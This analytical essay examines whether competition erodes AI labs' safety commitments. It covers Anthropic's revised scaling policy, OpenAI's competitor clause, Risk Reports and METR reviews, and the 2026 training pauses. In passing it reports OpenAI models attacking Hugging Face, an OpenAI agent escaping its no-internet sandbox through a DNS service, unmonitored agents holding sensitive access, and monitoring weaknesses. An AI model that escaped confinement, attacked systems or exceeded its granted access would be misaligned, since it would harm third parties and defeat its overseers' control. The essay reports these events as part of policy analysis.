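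Anthropic also removed a threshold when it was finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could replace an entry-level remote researcher, explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to write an affirmative case. Anthropic had not avoided the subject, since it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the revision removed a commitment to give the public a specific argument for safety that it was close to having to meet.

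Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish two kinds of documents. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" but not binding.

Anthropic also formally allows the argument that someone else would create the same risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

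### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for changing its promise was the collective action problem described earlier. If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen," so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do, much as inspection stations in Chile became more lenient before a competitor opened nearby. Co-founder Jared Kaplan similarly told TIME that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors pressed ahead.

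Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had been pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He also pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast," and that the company was responsible for that impression.

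Firstpost reports that Anthropic publicly confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause training or delay new models, which suggests that it gave up an actual commitment and not just the impression of one.

Another of Anthropic's reasons is unrelated to falling behind. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to announce it, so a rule meant to make Anthropic careful could make it less honest about the danger.

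### When Anthropic would still have to wait

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out when the company will respond to its competitors' behavior. The strictest promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which by version 3.4 meant models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
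| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
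| A competitor is close behind or ahead and cannot make the argument | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from the other three and describes the kind of race people worry about most. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it may still pause in that situation, but it has not promised to.

Even a clear lead guarantees only a limited delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs a year to make a strong argument for safety. It waits, and after six months its lead has shrunk to three months. If it doesn't consider that lead significant, it can go ahead without the argument.

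Anthropic came close to testing these rules in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

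One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the normal rate of progress. Anthropic explains that this means much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If more computing power and better methods together normally make training effectively 9 times larger in a year, doubling the rate would make it about 81 times larger, which is two years' growth in one.

Whether Anthropic then had to delay anything depended on its rivals. Clear evidence that no competitor was close would have been hard to find, since Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's models had been more useful than Anthropic's for part of the previous quarter. Showing that every close competitor could make a strong argument for safety would have been just as hard. The last row of the table therefore probably applied, which left Anthropic free to continue or wait.

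The announcement supports the company's point about incentives. In February, when crossing a threshold would have created a heavy obligation, Anthropic decided that it had not crossed one. In November, when much less was at stake, it announced that it had met a higher threshold before any released model had clearly done so. Its models had also improved enormously in between, so the policy change explains only part of the difference.

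### How the Risk Reports work in practice

Risk Reports let outsiders criticize Anthropic's reasoning as well as its conclusions. In May 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR updated its review to account for them.

In the second report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed that one of its classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. So one of the existing safeguards that Anthropic kept in its policy had not been fully working.

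In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits he was wrong to doubt that risk reports would reveal much. He lists incidents that a company wanting to publish only good news would have left out, including a training run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behavior and a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think the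 company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because the models are weak, it may rise as they improve. The old pause commitment was designed for that situation and tied safeguards to the models' growing abilities. A critical review can't force a pause, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still decide whether to go ahead.

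The reviewers also worked under restrictions. For the October review, they saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it did not remove anything. METR got far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Competition can thus weaken the public reporting that was supposed to make up for a promise that competition had made too hard to keep.

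The same access let METR disagree with Anthropic about timing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research.

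Anthropic has also met some of the goals in its Roadmap. One was to have an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed this goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it published the goal in advance, so others can at least compare the two.

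### OpenAI's clause and its equivalents elsewhere

OpenAI made its safeguards conditional on rivals ten months before Anthropic released version 3. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on April 15, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to meet four conditions:

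- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's

The public acknowledgment is the most useful of these because outsiders can check it. OpenAI's own leaders judge the rest, after advice from its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI is not known to have announced any use of the clause. In the summer of 2026, it instead tightened its safeguards when it held back training runs for Astra. Its framework requires protections for a model with "critical" abilities during development, not just at launch.

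Google DeepMind wrote a broader condition two months before OpenAI, in the February 2025 version of its framework. The company treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not set out a test like OpenAI's four conditions.

A framework can depend on rivals even without a clause about competitors. Meta's 2025 framework based its limits on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a limit might not apply if a rival had already released a model that could do the same. xAI's 2025 framework weighed a model's benefits against its dangers, so the company could release a model with risky hacking skills if it expected the model to help defenders more than attackers. That test does not mention rivals, but a company under competitive pressure may find it easy to pass.

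### How one company's clause can activate another's

Suppose four companies have equally capable models and measure their safeguards by the share of dangerous requests they block. Three of them have a clause like OpenAI's. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After D's release | After D improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Company B | 97% | 85% | 85% |
| Company C | 95% | 80% | 80% |
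| Company D, with no clause | Not yet released | 60% | 95% |

Company D's release lets C loosen its safeguards to 80%, which is still more protective than D's. Company B can now cite two rivals with weaker safeguards, and A can cite three. All three keep their promise to be more protective than the rival that prompted the change. If D then raises its safeguards to 95%, the clause does not require the others to restore theirs. OpenAI's announcement of its clause describes how the company may loosen its requirements but gives no schedule for restoring them.

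The condition about overall risk may not prevent this. While D's model is available, a criminal can use that one, so C can plausibly argue that its change adds little danger, and so can A and B. But once D has fixed its model, the other three are the main source of danger, and each can defend its weaker safeguards by pointing to the other two.

OpenAI's rules could affect Anthropic's in a similar way. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety if every competitor close to a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If OpenAI used its clause and could no longer make that argument, Anthropic's promise would no longer apply, even if Google DeepMind remained careful.

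Conditional promises can also keep safeguards from improving. If two companies each promise to adopt stronger security once the other does, both can keep their word forever without becoming more secure. This is the assurance problem described earlier, and to solve it, one company has to strengthen its security first or a government has to require both to do so.

There is no documented case of one company's clause activating another's. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, worry that other companies may simply use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like Risk Reports. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its first, and many modeled theirs on it.

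### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The best systematic evidence concerns the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

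A score of zero means that the public could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. The company may still have defenses that it keeps secret for good reason. The study also scored each company only once, so it can't show whether companies were becoming less careful.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index grades companies repeatedly. But an overall grade, such as Anthropic's C+ in summer 2026, can stay the same when a company drops one promise and improves something else, as Anthropic did that year. To measure erosion, someone would have to list each promise in its original wording and check it again every year.

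### An honest condition or an empty promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3, mainly because they thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Keeping the promise would have meant either pausing and falling behind, or relying on the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk its models added. They preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly, explain why, and report more about the danger.

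They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. If they are right, the public lost little protection and gained a more accurate idea of what the company would do. A false promise can be harmful, because lawmakers who believe that companies will stop voluntarily have less reason to pass a law requiring them to.

Critics answer that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are reckless, but Anthropic no longer promises anything in that case. Mowshowitz described outsiders who now consider such commitments worthless, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The old promise could have been useful even if Anthropic was likely to break it. As Williams and Freund acknowledged, launching without the required safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning and might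 have moved other companies or governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the danger is too high but defends launching anyway is unlikely to have the same effect.

The dispute continued that autumn, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among actions he thought were at odds with Anthropic's image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made for safety.

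Soon afterward, on November 30, Anthropic used that flexibility to delay its latest frontier model by six weeks so it could strengthen protections against unauthorized hacking. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy does not appear to have required the delay, so Anthropic could still hold back without the rule. But it can also end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, without having to explain a broken promise.

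Honesty is a good reason to remove a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but not a reason to promise nothing when a careless rival is close. By the rough estimate given earlier, a six-week delay costs Anthropic about $2.5 billion, which it can afford. It could therefore have promised to delay at least that long whenever its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals were doing. Williams and Freund suggested other promises that would not depend on competitors, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals or requiring board approval before releasing especially capable models.

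## Was competition the cause, and why did some restraint survive it?

A company can loosen a safeguard for reasons unrelated to its rivals. It may learn that a danger is smaller than it feared, or that a rule does not work in practice. Its leaders may want more profit or may never have liked the rule, or a government may pressure them. Competition is a convincing cause only if it explains the timing and details of a change better than these alternatives. It also has to be consistent with the cases, including several in 2026, in which companies held back despite their rivals.

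### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Competition | Safeguards loosen when rivals move or seem about to, and executives mention rivals in private |
| New evidence of lower risk | The company can produce the evidence, and its own safety staff accept it |
| Unworkable rules | Staff complain about the rule before any rival moves, and the new rule serves the same purpose |
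| Ordinary profit-seeking | Companies without close rivals loosen their safeguards too |
| Leaders' own wishes | The change follows a new leader or a long-held plan |
| Government pressure | The change follows an official demand and gives the government what it asked for |

Profit-seeking is the hardest of these to separate from competition, because a rival affects a company mainly by making delay more expensive. One way to separate them is to ask whether the company would have made the same choice without the rival. In the invented release decision, the company wanted profit in every version but waited when it had no close rival. A constant motive also cannot, by itself, explain why a company changed course in a particular month.

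### Three cases tested

Competition best explains why Google weakened its reviews after ChatGPT launched. Neither the desire for profit nor a change of leadership explains the timing, because Google wanted profits throughout the two years in which it kept its chatbots from the public, and Sundar Pichai was in charge before and after. If Google had weakened its reviews because new evidence showed lower risk, that evidence should have persuaded its own reviewers, yet two of them recommended blocking Bard. The fairness score of 99% may have been an unrealistic target, but Google began to relax it only after a rival launched. None of the published accounts describes a government asking Google to hurry.

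Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment probably had more than one cause. Lower risk is a poor explanation, because two weeks earlier the company had written that it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, and in August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. There is more support for the claim that the old rules were unworkable, since Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year. But if that had been the only problem, Anthropic could have promised a shorter delay that it was sure it could keep to. Instead, it made its promise depend on its lead and on how careful its rivals were, which suggests that competition mattered too.

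Government pressure does not appear to explain Anthropic's new policy, although the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day that Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic had begun rewriting the policy long before then. Hegseth's demand concerned military uses of Claude, and the company refused it two days later.

The evidence on military work is less clear. OpenAI, then Meta, then Google loosened their bans, which is consistent with companies following their rivals but also with a shared change of opinion. Hegseth's threat came more than a year after Google's change, the last of the three, so it can't have caused them, although officials may have made quieter requests earlier. Anthropic, the only company that faced a documented threat, kept its two remaining limits. Competition for government contracts is a plausible cause, but nobody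 has shown that it was the main one.

### Coincidences and excuses

In all three cases a company loosened a restraint. Studying only such cases makes competition look more powerful than it is, partly because AI companies release models so often. Suppose a company has five rivals that each launch a model every three months, on unrelated dates. The chance that at least one launched in the past month is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. A company that changed its policy on a random day would therefore usually seem to be reacting to a rival. To find out whether launches cause erosion, a researcher also has to count the launches after which no company loosened a restraint.

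Cases where restraint survived are harder to find because testers have no reason to complain to a journalist about getting an extra week, as they might about losing one. Dario Amodei's refusal to rush the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet became public largely because he described it himself.

Competition is also a convenient excuse. One test of whether it is more than that is whether a company would accept more restraint if its rivals had to accept it too. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei announced that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. For a law that would bind every company, he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

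Amodei therefore wanted a wait four to six times as long if rivals had to wait too. The difference, 46 to 76 days, is a rough estimate of how much competition reduces Anthropic's restraint. It may be too high, because Anthropic gives up nothing by supporting a long wait until lawmakers pass it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also calls its own rule an experiment and that Amodei said the 14 days could grow over time.

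OpenAI similarly argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, Constantin reports. But in the same post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." So competition constrains them, but they also value it. A company under competitive pressure can still be partly responsible for that pressure, as OpenAI was when it rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumor.

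### Four decisions to hold back

Four decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 are useful to compare, because the companies made them under different conditions.

| Decision | Length | Lead over rivals | Incident at the company beforehand | Rival already slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | About two months | Probably large in hacking | None reported | None reported |
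| OpenAI pauses some training, late July | Two weeks | Unclear | Yes | No |
| OpenAI pauses again, September | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Rivals had called for it |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | At least six weeks | A few months at most | No, according to Amodei | Yes |

No single condition was present in all four cases. Restraint requires neither an incident nor a rival that is already slowing down. Anthropic held back twice without an incident.

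### Mythos Preview and the value of a lead

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

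A company with that kind of lead loses less by waiting, as did the company without a close rival in the invented example. Anthropic used the time to build safeguards, and in June it released a model of the same class for general use, which passed some requests to a weaker model.

Restricting the model also advertised how powerful it was, and some researchers had suspected in 2019 that GPT-2 was restricted for publicity. Epoch AI's mixed findings give some support to the same suspicion about the newer model. But publicity alone doesn't explain why Anthropic kept safeguards on the general version even though they made it less useful to some paying customers.

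### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI paused some research because a danger had already become visible. Immediately after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful actions) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps and says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

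Some of the cost of restraint is permanent. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to watch its models during training and testing, which it estimates add about 20% to the computing needed to run those models. A company can end a pause whenever it likes, but it has to pay for monitoring with every experiment it runs.

OpenAI also had a written rule to follow. Its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "critical" threshold, and this was its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the rule can't explain the first part of the slowdown, because the training pause began in late July and OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra might have reached the threshold until August 7. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," but its own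 chronology suggests that the attack at least determined when it paused training, and that the written rule then helped keep the restrictions on Astra in place.

The second pause followed an incident even more closely. On September 20 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Five days later OpenAI disclosed the escape and said it was pausing training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). A company researcher said that OpenAI had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems. OpenAI later said that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin).

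OpenAI also risked losing more researchers if it continued. Several people who had led its safety work had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Fear of losing staff can make a company hurry, but here it may have helped persuade OpenAI to slow down.

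### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed its next model without such a trigger, postponing pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But he had argued in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face "had happened to them," so another company's incident may still have influenced him.

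Several things made waiting easier for Anthropic than it would have been a year earlier. It had just introduced Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had a new model to sell during the delay. Its initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, and OpenAI had already lost weeks to a delay of its own.

Investors did not punish the decision either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That rise was worth about $260 billion based on the company's valuation at its stock market debut, or roughly a hundred times the $2.5 billion that a six-week delay might cost it. The price had been volatile for days and other news may have moved it, so investors were not necessarily rewarding caution. Still, the rise counts against the claim that shareholders will always force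 a company to hurry.

Customers may have been less pleased. The earlier pledges to slow down had unsettled some startups that build products on the two companies' models, according to the headline of Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Some startups may have designed their products expecting a better model every few months.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 2026 delays of known length lasted from two weeks to about two months, all within that gap. Competition may therefore have limited how long the companies held back, even when it did not prevent the delays.

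### Did it help that rivals moved together?

By mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026).

These statements can't explain OpenAI's first pause, which came before them. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was not slowing down at that point. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said publicly that its own safeguards made one unnecessary for its most capable models, Axios reported. OpenAI still stopped some of its work, which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do unless the danger to itself had become large enough to change its payoffs.

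The companies' willingness to take further steps depended more on joint action. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." That month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In November, OpenAI proposed a common measure for the limits it wanted, based on how well a model predicts text. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

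The most concrete joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to it in September 2026 without setting any dates. In December they accepted deadlines, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
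- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A shared deadline helps with the assurance problem because no company has to go first. But the pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. None of the five commitments requires a company to delay a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, so hiring an auditor is a smaller step for them than for the others. The accord fits the earlier pattern in which rivals copied Anthropic's less demanding safety practices more readily than its more demanding ones.

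### Political threats

Politicians gave the companies another reason to hold back. By August 2026, US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) linked OpenAI's slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. In *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, Bonifacic (2026) inferred from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company was also worried about regulation.

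A company that expects a strict law may slow down voluntarily to show that lawmakers don't need to pass one. This could explain some of OpenAI's behavior, though the same attack that alarmed politicians gave OpenAI a direct reason to stop. The explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for the power to block dangerous models. He wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling," so that states could go further. Someone trying only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that, though a company may still want to influence a law it thinks is coming.

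Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is the best evidence that restraint did not depend on this threat, because it came months before the attack on Hugging Face set off the summer's political reaction.

### What the skeptics say

Siegler lists three cynical explanations for the summer's slowdown. The companies may have wanted to shut out smaller competitors by getting rules those competitors could not meet. They may have wanted to cut spending before selling shares to the public, or they may have run out of computing power.

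The drawbridge explanation, which David Sacks also favored when he accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, concerns the laws they request. It explains the sacrifices they have already made alone, such as OpenAI's stopped research and extra monitoring, only as a way to look sincere. Saving money is a plausible motive for OpenAI, which was using up cash and later postponed its stock market listing, but that motive alone would not explain choosing safeguards that need 20% more computing. A shortage of chips would explain slower training, but not why the slowdown began right after an attack.

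Other critics accept that the caution is sincere but consider it far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. After learning of the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He supposed that AI might reach the most dangerous level of ability after six more generations of Claude. The waiting periods would then total 84 days, compared with roughly 12 to 18 months at the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for a law.

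Anthropic's speed also makes the six-week delay look smaller. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose a new generation used to take eight months and now takes four. A six-week delay would extend that to about five and a half months, which is still much faster than before.

It is also unclear whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its chips for the later stages of their training anyway. The delay would then be an ordinary gap between pretraining runs. Another commenter replied that someone at Anthropic would probably expose such a deception.

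Anthropic's stock market filing is somewhat better evidence. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, probably the same delay, to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic would risk legal liability if it had invented the delay. A training schedule written before the decision would be stronger evidence, because it would show when the run was due to start and what the chips were meant to do in the meantime. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could ask for one.

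Both companies kept launching finished models during these months. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after it announced the August pause, and GPT-6.2 followed in November. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 three weeks before Amodei revealed the training delay. Their customers therefore kept getting better models, and most of the cost of the training delays will come later, when the delayed models would have been ready to sell.

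## Which pressures acted fastest?

Employees and investors together reversed Sam Altman's firing in four days. The conditions that investors attached to OpenAI's funding took about a year to remove the caps on their returns. Contrasts like this suggest that each channel has a typical speed, perhaps in this order:

- joint pressure from staff and investors works in days
- rival launches work in days to weeks
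- contracts work in weeks to months
- funding conditions work in months to years
- public narratives, such as the claim that delay helps China, work over years

The dated cases support parts of this ordering, but several break it, and the result depends heavily on which event counts as the trigger.

### A lag and a lifetime

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022.

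Google's first documented erosion came before it announced Bard. In December, Jen Gennai told her reviewers that a lower fairness score might be enough, so Google's lag after ChatGPT's release was between 1 and 31 days. Google took 68 days to present a rival product.

Anthropic made its pause commitment in September 2023 and removed it on February 24, 2026, about 29 months later. That period starts when Anthropic made the promise, not when a competitor put pressure on it, so it doesn't measure how fast the pressure acted. A company could keep a promise for years and then drop it a week after a rival's launch.

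Anthropic's lag can't be calculated because the company was responding to what it expected rivals to do, rather than to a dated event. The start of the erosion is also debatable. GovAI points out that the second version of the policy, from October 2024, already had a broader exception for rivals, so Anthropic first loosened the promise about 13 months after making it.

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted more than six years, but Google may have had little reason to break it for most of that time. The promise's duration therefore doesn't show that competition affects Google more slowly than it affects Anthropic.

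### The cases side by side

Where the record gives only a month, the range runs from the shortest possible lag to the longest.

| Trigger | First documented erosion | Lag in days | Main channel | Other channels | Evidence | Reversed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon turns against Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI takes classified work on terms that critics call loose, within hours | Under 1 | Customer contract | Need for revenue | Strong on timing, disputed on the limits | No |
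| Altman's firing, November 17, 2023 | Three of the directors who fired him lose their seats, November 21 | 4 | Staff and investors | Cloud partner | Strong on events, but no safety rule changed | Partly: a safety committee can now stop releases |
| ChatGPT's launch, November 30, 2022 | Google's head reviewer suggests accepting lower fairness scores, December 2022 | 1–31 | Rival launch | Investors | Strong | None reported |
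| Google makes some safeguards depend on rivals, February 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause, April 15, 2025 | 46–73 | Rival's policy | Fear of China | Weak | No |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 20, 2025 | OpenAI's testers report having only days, April 2025 | About 80 at most | Rival launch | Unclear | Moderate | Unclear |
| GPT-4 finishes training, August 2022 | Microsoft tests it in India without the joint board's approval, November 2022 | 62–121 | Cloud contract | Rivalry in search | Strong on the test, weak on the trigger | Partly: Microsoft later limited conversations |
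| OpenAI drops its general military ban, January 2024 | Meta makes an exception to its own ban, November 2024 | 275–334 | Rival's policy | Government demand | Weak | No |
| Investors make funding depend on restructuring, October 2024 | OpenAI removes the caps on returns, October 2025 | 335–395 | Funding conditions | Computing costs | Strong on the terms, weak on safety | No |
| None dated | OpenAI refuses chips to its safety team, by May 2024 | Unknown | Computing costs | Board crisis | Moderate | No |
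| None dated | OpenAI leaves one week for GPT-4o's tests, May 2024 | Unknown | Rival launch | Unclear | Strong on the week, weak on the rival | OpenAI promised more time |
| None dated | Anthropic loosens its pause commitment, October 2024 | Unknown | Expected behavior of rivals | Belief in staying at the frontier | Strong that competition mattered | Not the rule, though Anthropic has since delayed a model |
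| None dated | Anthropic seeks money from Gulf states, 2025 | Unknown | Computing costs | Investors | Strong | None reported |

Companies can also react quickly without any documented loss of a safeguard. OpenAI declared its code red 13 days after Google released Gemini 3, and it launched GPT-5.2 ten days later. Sun (2025), citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it forward to December 9. The model came out on December 11, at most 20 days earlier than first planned. The earlier launch would count as erosion only if OpenAI cut testing time to achieve it, and nobody has reported that it did.

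### Does the ordering hold?

Only one case, at OpenAI in November 2023, supports the claim that staff and investors act in days, and there they removed directors rather than a safety rule. The investors had a share sale pending and the employees had job offers from Microsoft, so both could make threats that would take effect within days. Each group was slower when it acted alone. Google kept its chatbots from the public for about another year after Noam Shazeer left over that decision, and OpenAI's investors waited about a year for the restructuring they had demanded.

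Google's response to ChatGPT fits the range for rival launches. The shortened tests of o3 may not, because they came up to 80 days after DeepSeek released R1, though OpenAI may have cut the testing time weeks before anyone reported it. TechBriefly (2025) links the rush to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead, especially of open models such as DeepSeek's. GPT-2 is a clearer exception, because OpenAI kept to its staged release for months after other developers had published larger models.

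Microsoft's test in India falls within the weeks or months expected of a contract. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon took hours, but talks had probably begun earlier, because they could hardly have settled terms for classified networks in an afternoon.

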